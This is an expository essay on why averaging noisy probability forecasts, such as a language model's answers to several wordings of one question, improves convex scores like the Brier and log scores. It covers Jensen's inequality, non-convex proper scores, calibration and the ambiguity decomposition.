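# Why averaging improves the score of any noisy probabilistic predictor

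## Forecasts, scores and averages over prompts

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a claim that will turn out true or false. People often combine several forecasts of the same claim by taking their mean, which tends to score better than the individual forecasts. Economists have long known this about panels of macroeconomic forecasters. Researchers now also ask a language model the same question in several wordings and average the probabilities it gives, which usually improves the score too. At least part of the improvement comes from the arithmetic of averaging, and researchers need to know how large that part is before they can use the improvement to learn about the model.

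### From a prompt to a probability

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To get a probability for a claim, researchers write a prompt whose continuation answers the question, such as the claim followed by "True or False?". Suppose the model puts 0.60 on "True", 0.15 on "False", and the remaining 0.25 on words that don't answer the question. Researchers usually then rescale, which gives P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses this formula for one of the three estimators it compares. Researchers can also ask the model for a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count the answers. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) illustrates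 the counting method with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 trials, the researcher infers a confidence of around 95% that he did.

These numbers also depend on the temperature and the wording of the question. Temperature is a setting, chosen by the user, that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities. In the example above, "True" is four times as probable as "False" at temperature 1, which gives a probability of 0.8. With the same model and prompt, the odds become sixteen to one at temperature 0.5, which gives 0.94, and two to one at temperature 2, which gives 0.67. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training, typically 1, may serve as a non-arbitrary standard. A standard wording is harder to identify.

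The wording of a prompt can affect the confidence estimate. Matta and colleagues took 1,500 facts, put each to a model in two paraphrases, and estimated its confidence each time from the agreement among 16 sampled answers. The estimate differed between paraphrases by 0.163 on average. Some of that difference must come from the sampling, because two estimates of the same 50% frequency, each based on 16 answers, would differ by about 0.14 on average. Estimates taken directly from the model's output (stated percentages, True/False probabilities) differed by only 0.025, but they were clustered so close to certainty that they had little room to move. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found its own measure largely stable under ordinary paraphrase, though not under changes in the order of the evidence. The size of the effect therefore varies with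 the method and with what is changed in the prompt, and it is not always large.

A researcher who does find a spread may decline to choose among the wordings and use them all. The result is a prompt ensemble. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of prompting methods, give its simplest form as

P(z | x) = (1/K) · Σ P(z | fᵢ(x)),

where x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the i-th of K prompts built from it, and z is the answer. If four wordings of a question yield 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the ensemble's forecast is 0.7. The survey also covers weighted means, averages of log-probabilities and majority votes. Weights usually bring in outside information, because researchers set them by how well each prompt does on questions whose answers they already have; the method in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025), for example, favours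 the wordings that fit a validation set. As for why one should combine prompts at all, Liu and colleagues offer practical reasons: different prompts have complementary strengths, finding the single best one is hard, and performance becomes steadier. None of these reasons mentions anything the model believes.

### Scoring a forecast

Saying that the ensemble does better requires a score, and two are standard for claims that are either true or false. Let p be the forecast, and let the outcome y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)². The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so it is −ln p if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. Both are losses, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores as follows.

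| Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 |
| Claim false | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 |

The two scores differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. If a claim proves false, a forecast of 0.99 has a Brier loss of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Its log loss is 4.6, and a forecast of exactly 1 would have an infinite log loss. Published figures can be hard to compare because conventions differ. Some authors drop the minus sign of the log score, so that higher is better, and some compute the Brier score as a sum over both possible answers, which doubles the Brier figures in the table to 0.08 and 1.28.

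Both scores are proper. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probability can expect no better score from announcing anything else. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true probability is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so only an honest forecast achieves the best expected score. Not every plausible score has this property. The absolute difference |p − y|, for example, rewards exaggeration. If an event has a true probability of 0.8, the honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.32, and rounding up to 1 lowers it to 0.20.

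Calibration is often discussed alongside propriety, but it is a property of a collection of forecasts rather than of a scoring rule. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the events given a probability of 70% happen. Matta and colleagues give the example of a constant forecast equal to the model's overall accuracy, which is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate easy questions from hard ones. Suppose that 70 of 100 events occur. Someone who says 0.7 every time is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone else says 0.9 for fifty of the events, of which 45 occur, and 0.5 for the other fifty, of which 25 occur. This second forecaster is also calibrated, but has a better score of 0.17 because the forecasts separate the more likely events from the less likely ones.

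The distinction matters here because studies of prompt ensembles often report calibration error, which they compute by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing the mean forecast in each bin with the frequency of success. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), on models that control robots from images and written instructions, reports that this error generally falls as more reworded instructions are averaged. Averaging does not guarantee this. Suppose two forecasters each see a different one of two fair coins and forecast whether both show heads. Each says 0.5 on seeing heads and 0 on seeing tails, so each is perfectly calibrated. Their average is 0.5 when both coins show heads and the event is certain, and 0.25 when only one does and the event is impossible. The average is therefore poorly calibrated, even though its expected Brier score is about 0.094, better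 than the 0.125 each forecaster gets alone. Because the two measures can move in opposite directions, a report that averaging helped is ambiguous unless it specifies which one improved.

### The inference to a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain would regard 80 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Whether language models have credences is disputed. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that they do, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual ways of inferring them from a model's output may not measure them accurately.

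This last worry suggests a picture in which the credence lies behind the outputs. On this picture the model has one underlying credence c in the claim, and the probability it gives under the i-th prompt is that credence plus an error which depends on the wording:

pᵢ = c + eᵢ.

The number c is a latent credence, meaning that nobody observes it directly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat belief as a hidden variable that any one output may reflect "only noisily". They infer its value for each case from the responses to a set of 16 prompts, then test whether that value predicts held-out responses. Matta and colleagues also refer to a latent credence, but as a standard for judging a model's reported confidence, and they explicitly do not assume that the model has such a credence.

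Averaging a model's forecasts over many wordings of a question produces a better score than the separate forecasts get. One might infer that the average reveals the model's credence, c, because each wording contributes its own error and these errors tend to cancel, leaving a forecast close to c. In the same way, the mean of many thermometer readings is closer to the temperature than a typical single reading is. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes a similar argument. It finds that sampling across varied paraphrases improves calibration, and explains this by saying that the paraphrases better capture "the underlying distribution over the input's meaning". This claim is about meanings rather than beliefs, but it also treats the improvement as evidence that sampling has uncovered something underlying.

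The improvement would have appeared whether or not the forecasts reflected a credence. The Brier and log scores are both convex, meaning that between any two points, the graph of the score against the forecast never rises above the straight line joining them. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged forecast therefore cannot exceed the average of the separate losses. For the four earlier forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the Brier scores average 0.115 if the claim is true, while the mean forecast, 0.7, scores 0.09. If the claim is false, the figures are 0.515 and 0.49. The mean forecast does better by 0.025 in both cases, and it would do so even if the same four numbers had been drawn from a hat.

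The objection also arises outside language models. McNees (1992), in *The uses and abuses of 'consensus' forecasts*, pointed to "tautological properties" that ensure consensus forecasts in economics do better than most individual ones. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Error of Crowds*, argued that averaging reduces squared error only because the loss is convex, and that someone facing a concave loss would have no such reason to average. Manski (2016), in *Interpreting Point Predictions*, traced the accuracy of the mean prediction to an "algebraic basis" and questioned using a single combined prediction to summarize what many forecasters believe. His earlier paper, *When Consensus Choice Dominates Individualism* (2010), applied the same inequality to decisions. If people share an objective but choose different actions, and the payoff is concave in the action, adopting the mean action yields a larger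 total payoff in every state of the world, even if they disagree about what that state will be.

The argument requires the forecasts to be "noisy" only in the sense that they differ. They need not be independent, unbiased or scattered around a true value. Suppose a claim is true and two prompts yield 0.1 and 0.3. Both forecasts are badly wrong in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.49, which average 0.65, while their mean of 0.2 scores 0.64. The gain is small, but no amount of shared error would remove it. Writing the forecasts as pᵢ = c + eᵢ does not by itself show that they are scattered around some real value c, because any list of numbers can be written that way, with any c, if the errors make up the difference. The equation becomes a hypothesis about the model only when someone adds a restriction on the errors that the data could violate.

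Models may still have credences, and averaging over prompts may still be a good idea, but the argument so far suggests an order in which to judge a reported improvement. The first step is to check whether the score is convex, because without convexity the improvement was not guaranteed and would need a different explanation. If the score is convex, one can calculate from the forecasts how much better the mean forecast had to score than the individual forecasts did on average. The next step is to check what the mean forecast was compared with. Convexity doesn't guarantee that it will beat a prompt fixed in advance or the best prompt in the set. In economics, McNees found that for any given variable roughly a third of individual forecasters were more accurate than the consensus. The last step is to ask what the result is evidence for, and whether a latent credence would have led anyone to expect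 a different number.

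## Checking that the score is convex

A score can have other properties that forecasters want without being convex. Some proper scores are not convex, and neither is plain accuracy. Checking a score for convexity means looking at how its loss varies with the forecast for each outcome.

### Jensen's inequality

Fix the outcome of a question, and let L(p) be the loss of a forecast p. Let the forecasts p₁, …, pₖ have weights λ₁, …, λₖ, none of them negative, that add up to 1. For an ordinary mean each weight is 1/k. If L is convex, then

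L(Σ λᵢpᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢL(pᵢ).

The left side is the loss of the averaged forecast, and the right side is the average of the separate losses. The inequality is named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, who proved it in 1906.

A graph is enough to prove this for two forecasts. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their log losses are 1.61 and 0.22. These are two points on the curve −ln p, and the straight line joining them is a chord. The midpoint of the chord is above 0.5, the mean forecast, at a height of 0.92, the mean of the two losses. The curve's height at 0.5 is 0.69. A convex curve never rises above its chords, so the mean forecast's loss is never greater than the mean of the two losses. Unequal weights correspond to other points on the chord. With weights of 3/4 on 0.2 and 1/4 on 0.8, the averaged forecast is 0.35, where the chord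 has a height of 1.26 and the curve has a height of 1.05.

With more forecasts it is easier to use a tangent. Let m be the weighted mean of the forecasts, and draw the line that touches the curve at m, with slope s. A convex curve lies on or above this line everywhere, so for every forecast

L(pᵢ) ≥ L(m) + s(pᵢ − m).

When we take the weighted average of both sides over all the forecasts, the deviations pᵢ − m average to zero, so the last term disappears and Jensen's inequality remains. The two sides are equal only if the curve meets the tangent at every forecast. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, this requires all the forecasts to be the same, so any disagreement produces some gain.

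Both sides of the inequality must use the same weights. If forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the event happens, the weighted mean forecast is 0.26 and its Brier score is 0.55. That is better than the weighted average of the two scores, 0.65, but worse than their plain average, 0.41. The inequality applies only to means. For forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 of an event that happens, the median forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, which is worse than the three members' average of 0.49.

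### The Brier and log scores

A smooth curve is convex if its second derivative is never negative. For the Brier score (p − y)², the second derivative is 2 whatever the outcome. For the log score, it is 1/p² if the event happens and 1/(1 − p)² if it does not. These are all positive, so both scores are strictly convex. Therefore, on any question and whatever the outcome, the linear pool (the ordinary mean of the forecasts) scores at least as well as its members do on average.

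Because the inequality holds on each question, it also holds for the average over any set of questions. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009), a mathematical study of scores for yes-or-no events, also proves the converse, that if the average loss is convex for every finite set of questions, the loss is convex for each outcome separately, so there are only two curves to check. The guarantee also holds when there are more than two possible answers. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) applies it to neural networks that sort images into many classes, and notes that under the log score or the Brier score the ensemble must outperform its average member. The continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use for forecasts of quantities such as rainfall, has the same guarantee because it adds up Brier scores over all possible thresholds.

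Because the log loss can be infinite, researchers often impose a floor on the probabilities. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) confines all probabilities to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. A floor makes the loss curve flat below the floor and steep just above it, so the curve is no longer convex. Take forecasts of 0 and 0.002 for an event that happens. With the floor, their losses are 6.91 and 6.21, an average of 6.56, but their mean of 0.001 has a higher loss of 6.91. Raising each forecast to the floor before averaging solves the problem. The mean is then 0.0015, with a loss of 6.50, and the members' average loss is still 6.56.

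### Proper scores that are not convex

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if only forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score. This definition compares expected losses under a fixed true probability q. The guarantee for averaging depends instead on the shape of the loss as a function of the forecast, for a fixed outcome.

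The two are easy to confuse because the theory of proper scores has its own curvature condition. When the true probability is q, the best expected Brier loss a forecaster can achieve is q(1 − q), which is zero when the event is certain or impossible and greatest when q is 0.5. The best expected loss is a concave function of q under any proper score, by a theorem that *Composite Binary Losses* credits to Savage. This concavity describes how the best expected loss varies with the true probability, but it does not determine how the loss varies with p after the event has happened.

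Convexity also doesn't imply propriety. The absolute difference |p − y| is convex but not proper, as the example of rounding 0.8 up to 1 showed. Its graph for each outcome is a straight line, so the averaged forecast's score equals the average of the members' scores.

The spherical score is strictly proper but not convex. It gives a forecast p the reward p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if the event happens and (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if it does not, so higher is better. These two rewards are the coordinates of the arrow (p, 1 − p) after it is rescaled to length one. If the event's true probability is q, the expected reward is the dot product of the rescaled arrow with the arrow (q, 1 − q). Because the rescaled arrow's length is fixed, the dot product is greatest when the two arrows point the same way. This happens only if p equals q, so the score is strictly proper.

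Suppose two forecasters give 0 and 0.4 to an event that happens. Their spherical rewards are 0 and 0.555, an average of about 0.277. Their mean forecast of 0.2 earns only about 0.243, so averaging lowers the reward. Averaging helps when the reward curves downward, but the spherical reward curves upward for forecasts below about 0.36 when the event happens. Averaging can therefore fail under this score only when some of the forecasts were far from the outcome. Even in this example, the mean was a reasonable choice beforehand, because it has the higher expected reward unless the true probability exceeds about 0.61, and neither forecaster put it above 0.4.

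*Composite Binary Losses* also contains an exact test for smooth, strictly proper scores of yes-or-no events. Under a proper score, the slopes of the two loss curves are linked. At a forecast of p, the slope is −(1 − p)w(p) if the event happens and p·w(p) if it does not, where w is the same function in both cases and never negative. This weight function is large where a small change in the forecast has a large effect on the loss. Differentiating the two slopes shows that both curves are convex if and only if

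−1/p ≤ w′(p)/w(p) ≤ 1/(1 − p) for every p between 0 and 1.

The condition lets the weight rise or fall with the forecast, but not too quickly. For the Brier score, w is constant, so the middle term is zero and the score satisfies the condition. For the log score, w is 1/(p(1 − p)) and the middle term is −1/p + 1/(1 − p), which also satisfies it. The spherical score fails because its middle term approaches 3 as p approaches 0, while the upper limit approaches 1. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) derives an equivalent condition as a special case of results for questions with several possible answers.

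A score can also fail to be convex because its weight changes too steeply near the ends, and averaging can then increase the loss of good forecasts. One of the proper scores listed in *Composite Binary Losses* comes from boosting, a way of training classifiers. Its loss is 2√(p/(1 − p)) when the event does not happen. In that case, forecasts of 0 and 0.2 have losses of 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while their mean of 0.1 has a loss of 0.67.

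Some work on language models uses non-convex scores. Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events under five strictly proper rewards, which were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two beta scores. Only the log and Brier scores are convex. The two beta scores have weight functions proportional to p(1 − p)⁷ and p⁷(1 − p)⁷, and *Composite Binary Losses* points out that a convex score cannot have a weight function that vanishes at 0 and 1. The score with weight p⁷(1 − p)⁷ is convex for both outcomes only when the forecast is between about 0.47 and 0.53. The guarantee for averaging depends on the score used for evaluation, not the training reward. If someone averages several forecasts from the model trained on the spherical reward and evaluates them with the Brier score, the mean forecast must still score at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average.

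The guarantee can also be recovered for non-convex proper scores by averaging transformed probabilities. *Composite Binary Losses* shows that every strictly proper score becomes convex on a scale stretched in proportion to w. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) develops the corresponding way of combining forecasts, called quasi-arithmetic pooling. For the spherical score, it combines 0 and 0.4 into about 0.247, which scores 0.312 if the event happens, compared with the members' average of 0.277. For the log score, it means averaging log-odds. However, an improvement reported for such a pool does not come from averaging the probabilities themselves.

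### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy counts a forecast as right if it is on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose three prompts give 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 to an event that happens. Two of the three are right, so their average accuracy is two thirds, but the mean forecast is 0.43, which is wrong. If the forecasts are instead 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, only one of the three is right, but their mean of 0.57 is right. Averaging can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and the effect of adding members depends on how the forecasts are spread around 0.5.

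Accuracy is not convex because its loss curve has a step. For an event that happens, the loss is 1 for any forecast below 0.5 and 0 for any forecast above it, so a chord drawn across the step passes below part of the curve, which cannot happen if the curve is convex. Accuracy is proper, since announcing the true probability gives the best expected score, but it is not strictly proper, because a forecast of 0.51 scores the same as one of 0.8. *Composite Binary Losses* proves that a convex proper score must be strictly proper, which also implies that accuracy cannot be convex.

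Binned calibration error, usually called expected calibration error, cannot be calculated one question at a time, because each forecast's contribution depends on the others in its bin. Turtel and colleagues, for example, use ten bins and weight each bin's error by the number of forecasts in it. If a forecast of 0.7 is alone in its bin and the event happens, the bin's error is 0.3. If nine other forecasts of 0.7 share the bin and six of their events happen, the bin's error is zero.

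Sorting questions into bins by forecast removes the guarantee. Within a fixed group of questions, the absolute difference between the mean forecast and the frequency is a convex function of the forecasts. If calibration error were computed over fixed groups, such as one per topic, the averaged forecast's error would therefore be no worse than the members' average error. But averaging changes the forecasts, which moves questions between bins, and errors that used to cancel within a bin may end up in separate bins, as happened with the two forecasters who each saw one coin.

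Their case is typical, since Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Such an average also lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities stay too close to the middle, and they recommend recalibrating it afterwards. If the individual forecasts are overconfident, however, the same pull toward the middle can reduce the calibration error. When a study reports that averaging over prompts improved calibration, as the study of robot-controlling models did, the arithmetic alone does not explain the result. The way the individual forecasts were miscalibrated must have helped.

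Averaging is not guaranteed to improve measures of ranking either. The most common is the AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Suppose the same three prompts, which gave forecasts of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 for an event that happens, each give 0.5 to another event that does not happen. Two of the prompts rank the pair correctly, so the average AUC-ROC is two thirds. The averaged forecasts, 0.43 and 0.5, rank the pair incorrectly, so their AUC-ROC is zero.

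### What holds for every proper score

Every proper score of a yes-or-no event, convex or not, gives a weaker guarantee that the mean is never worse than the worst member on any single question. Because w is never negative, the two slopes show that a higher forecast never increases the loss if the event happens and never reduces it if the event does not. The worst member is therefore the lowest forecast in the first case and the highest in the second, and the mean lies between them. Under the spherical score, for instance, the mean forecast of 0.2 received a reward of 0.243, while the forecast of 0 received none.

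This weaker guarantee does not carry over to a set of questions. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gives them probabilities of 0 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0. Each forecaster has an average spherical reward of 0.277, but the mean forecast is 0.2 for each event and has a reward of 0.243, less than either forecaster. This cannot happen with a convex score, because the mean forecast does at least as well on every question as the forecasters do on average, so over the whole set it cannot do worse than the worst of them.

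The table lists common metrics and whether the mean forecast must do at least as well as the average member. For a metric not in the table, one can reverse the sign if higher scores are better, then compute the loss at many pairs of forecasts and at their midpoints, separately for each outcome. If the loss at any midpoint is above the average loss of its pair, the metric is not convex.

| Metric | Guaranteed? | Reason |
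|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes, on every question | Convex for both outcomes |
| Log score | Yes, on every question | Convex for both outcomes; a floor on the probabilities must come before the averaging |
| Absolute difference | Yes, but the gain is always zero | The loss is a straight line for each outcome |
| Root mean squared error | Yes, over any fixed set of questions | It measures a distance between forecasts and outcomes, and distances are convex |
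| Continuous ranked probability score | Yes, on every question | It adds up Brier scores over thresholds |
| Spherical score | No | Strictly proper but not convex |
| Beta scores with weights that vanish at 0 and 1 | No | Strictly proper but not convex |
| Accuracy | No | The loss jumps at 0.5 |
| Expected calibration error | No | Averaging moves questions between bins |
| AUC-ROC | No | It depends on the order of forecasts across questions |

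## Calculating the gain under the Brier score

Jensen's inequality shows that averaging cannot raise a convex loss, but it does not give the size of the gain. Under the Brier score, the gain equals the variance of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

### Deriving the identity

Take k forecasts p₁, …, pₖ of one event, with mean m, and let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. The distance from a forecast to the outcome is the distance from the forecast to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the outcome:

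pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − m) + (m − y).

Squaring both sides splits the forecast's Brier score into three terms:

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)².

Now average over the forecasts. The last term is the same for every forecast, so its average is (m − y)², the loss of the mean forecast. The middle term is the cross term. Its factor 2(m − y) is also the same for every forecast, so it comes outside the average and leaves the average of pᵢ − m. That average is zero, because the forecasts above the mean exceed it by as much in total as the others fall short of it. The cross term therefore vanishes whatever the outcome, and moving the diversity to the other side gives

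(m − y)² = (1/k) · Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/k) · Σ (pᵢ − m)².

The loss of the mean forecast is the average loss of the individual forecasts minus their diversity, which is their variance around the mean. For example, forecasts of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.6. If the event happens, their average loss is 0.225 and their diversity is 0.065, so the loss of the mean is 0.16.

| Forecast | Squared distance from the mean | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
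|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average of the four | 0.065 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| Score of the mean forecast, 0.6 | | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Gain from averaging | | 0.065 | 0.065 |

The gain is 0.065 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of p has a loss of p² if the event does not happen and p² + (1 − 2p) if it does. The extra term, 1 − 2p, is linear in p, so its average over the four forecasts equals its value at their mean, and both are −0.2. The average loss and the loss of the mean forecast are therefore both 0.2 lower if the event happens, so the gain, which is the difference between them, is the same.

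Anyone who has the forecasts can therefore calculate the gain before learning the outcome, even though the scores themselves depend on the outcome. With a prompt ensemble, for example, a researcher might give a model four wordings of each of 500 questions. The researcher can then compute the variance of the four probabilities on each question and average the 500 variances to get the Brier gain over the average member, without using an answer key.

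The variance must be calculated within each question. If every wording gives 0.9 on one question and 0.1 on the next, averaging produces no gain, however much the forecasts vary across questions. The sum of squared deviations must also be divided by k. Many statistics programs divide by k − 1 by default, which would turn 0.065 into 0.087. If a reported gain over the average member still differs from the average variance by more than rounding error, the combined forecast was probably not the plain mean, or the two scores came from different sets of questions.

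If two forecasts differ by d, each lies d/2 from their mean, so averaging them gains d²/4. Small disagreements therefore yield very small gains. For example, averaging forecasts of 0.75 and 0.65 from two wordings gains 0.0025. In the study by Matta and colleagues, confidence estimates based on sampled answers differed by 0.163 on average between two paraphrases, so averaging each pair would gain at least 0.0066, and more if the differences were uneven, because squaring gives large differences more weight. For the estimates that differed by only 0.025, the minimum gain is below 0.0002. The largest possible gain on any question is 0.25, which requires half the forecasts to be 0 and the other half 1.

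### Weights and several answers

Nothing in the derivation depends on equal weights. If the forecasts have weights λᵢ that add up to 1, and m is now the weighted mean, the weighted average of pᵢ − m is still zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the resulting formula line by line:

(m − y)² = Σ λᵢ(pᵢ − y)² − Σ λᵢ(pᵢ − m)².

Suppose the four forecasts above have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order, and the event happens. The weighted mean is 0.71, with a loss of 0.084. The weighted average loss is 0.127, so the gain is 0.043. The gain is smaller than with equal weights, but the combined forecast is much better because the weights favour the forecasts closer to the outcome. If the event had not happened, the gain would have been the same, but the combined forecast would have been worse than the plain mean, with a loss of 0.504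 instead of 0.36. The identity also holds if some weights are negative, but its last sum can then be negative too, in which case the combined forecast has a higher loss than the weighted average loss.

For a question with several possible answers, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between probability and outcome over all the answers, where the outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The identity holds for each answer and therefore for their sum. Suppose one prompt yields probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three answers, and another yields 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The means are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the diversity is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. If the first answer is correct, the two losses are 0.26 and 0.98, which average 0.62, and the loss of the mean is 0.56. If the third is correct, the average loss is 1.02 and the loss of the mean is 0.96.

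Summing the squared errors for both answers to a yes-or-no question, as one convention does, doubles every term in the identity. If the event happens, the four forecasts then have an average loss of 0.45, their mean has a loss of 0.32, and the gain is 0.13. A study that reports a gain of 0.13 may therefore have found the same improvement as one that reports 0.065, if only the first scores both answers.

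### Ambiguity and the diversity prediction theorem

Machine-learning researchers usually credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. They studied ensembles of neural networks that each estimate a numerical quantity, and they called the spread of the networks' outputs the ambiguity, so the identity is known as the ambiguity decomposition. They stated it for weighted averages and remarked that it extends easily to several outputs. They were most interested in the fact that the ambiguity can be calculated without labels, which are the known right answers for the inputs. Labels are often expensive, while unlabelled inputs are often free, and they used this in three ways.

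They first estimated the error of an ensemble. Each network trains on most of the examples and is tested on the rest, which gives an estimate of the average error. Unlabelled inputs give the ambiguity, and subtracting it from the average error gives an estimate for the whole ensemble. They tried this with five small networks that learned a square wave from 200 examples, and the estimate agreed well with the error on new inputs. They also used the subtraction to choose the weights, searching for those that minimize the weighted average error minus the ambiguity. This search needs labels to estimate the error of each network, but only unlabelled inputs to estimate the relations between the networks.

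Krogh and Vedelsby also used the ambiguity for active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people should label next. Since the ensemble's error cannot be negative, the networks' average error is at least as large as the ambiguity. Strong disagreement on an input therefore guarantees a large average error there, though the networks can also agree and be wrong. Starting from a single example, Krogh and Vedelsby repeatedly added whichever of 800 random inputs had the highest ambiguity. The networks learned the square wave significantly better than networks trained on random examples.

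Social scientists call the identity the diversity prediction theorem. In *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of slides on how diversity affects group performance, Scott Page writes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". This is Krogh and Vedelsby's formula with equal weights and different notation.

| Probability forecasts | Krogh and Vedelsby | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast pᵢ | Output of one network, V^α(x) | One person's prediction, sᵢ |
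| Outcome y | Target value, f(x) | True value, θ |
| Mean m | Output of the ensemble, V̄(x) | The crowd's prediction, c |
| Gain from averaging | Ambiguity | Diversity |

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that this identity is also Pythagoras' theorem. Two forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 can be represented by the point (0.9, 0.3), their mean by (0.6, 0.6), and an event that happens by (1, 1). The last two points lie on the diagonal, and the line from the forecasts to their mean meets it at a right angle, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. The squares of the two shorter sides are 0.18 and 0.32, and the square of the hypotenuse is 0.5. Halving these gives the diversity (0.09), the loss of the mean (0.16) and the average loss (0.25).

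Page illustrates the theorem with a contest that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907, in which visitors to a livestock fair guessed the weight of an ox. The crowd's squared error was 0.6, the average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4. The mean guess was less than a pound out, while individual guesses were typically out by about 54 pounds. The theorem does not explain why the average squared error and the diversity were so close, because it would also hold if the mean had been 50 pounds out.

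Page also uses the theorem to explain why combining models worked in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how users would rate films. One team's best single model improved on Netflix's system by 6.8%, and a combination of the team's 107 models improved on that system by 8.4%. The theorem only compares the combination with the average model, so the combination's improvement over the best model needs another explanation.

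Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, complain that people often cite the ambiguity decomposition as the reason all ensembles work, although it applies only to squared loss and the arithmetic mean. The median of the four forecasts, for example, is 0.65. Its gain over the average member is 0.1025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not, so the gain cannot be calculated in advance. For other scores, the gain takes a different form and can depend on the outcome even when the forecasts are combined with a mean.

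### Does more diversity make a crowd more accurate?

Greater diversity does not by itself reduce a crowd's error, even though the theorem subtracts diversity from the average error. The loss of the mean, (m − y)², depends only on the mean and the outcome. If two forecasts of 0.6 become 0.9 and 0.3, the diversity rises from 0 to 0.09, the average loss also rises by 0.09, and the mean forecast is still 0.6. The gain from averaging grows only because the individual forecasts have become worse on average.

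If two sets of forecasts have the same average loss, the more diverse set has the better mean. Suppose one pair of forecasts is 0.5 and 0.5, another is 0.9 and 0.3, and the event happens. Both pairs have an average loss of 0.25. The mean of the first pair also has a loss of 0.25, but the mean of the second is 0.6, which has a loss of only 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the second pair has an average loss of 0.45, and its mean has a loss of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. We can measure how diverse the forecasts are before we know the outcome, but we usually can't tell whether two sets will have the same average loss.

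By the same identity, when forecasts change, the change in the loss of the mean equals the change in the average loss minus the change in diversity. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) uses this version to relate changes in people's opinions to changes in the accuracy of their group. If the last of the four forecasts above drops from 0.2 to 0, the diversity rises from 0.065 to 0.1125. If the event happens, the average loss rises by 0.09, nearly twice as much as the diversity, so the loss of the mean rises from 0.16 to 0.2025. If the event does not happen, the loss of the mean falls from 0.36 to 0.3025. The gain from averaging rises by 0.0475 in both cases, even though the mean becomes less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second.

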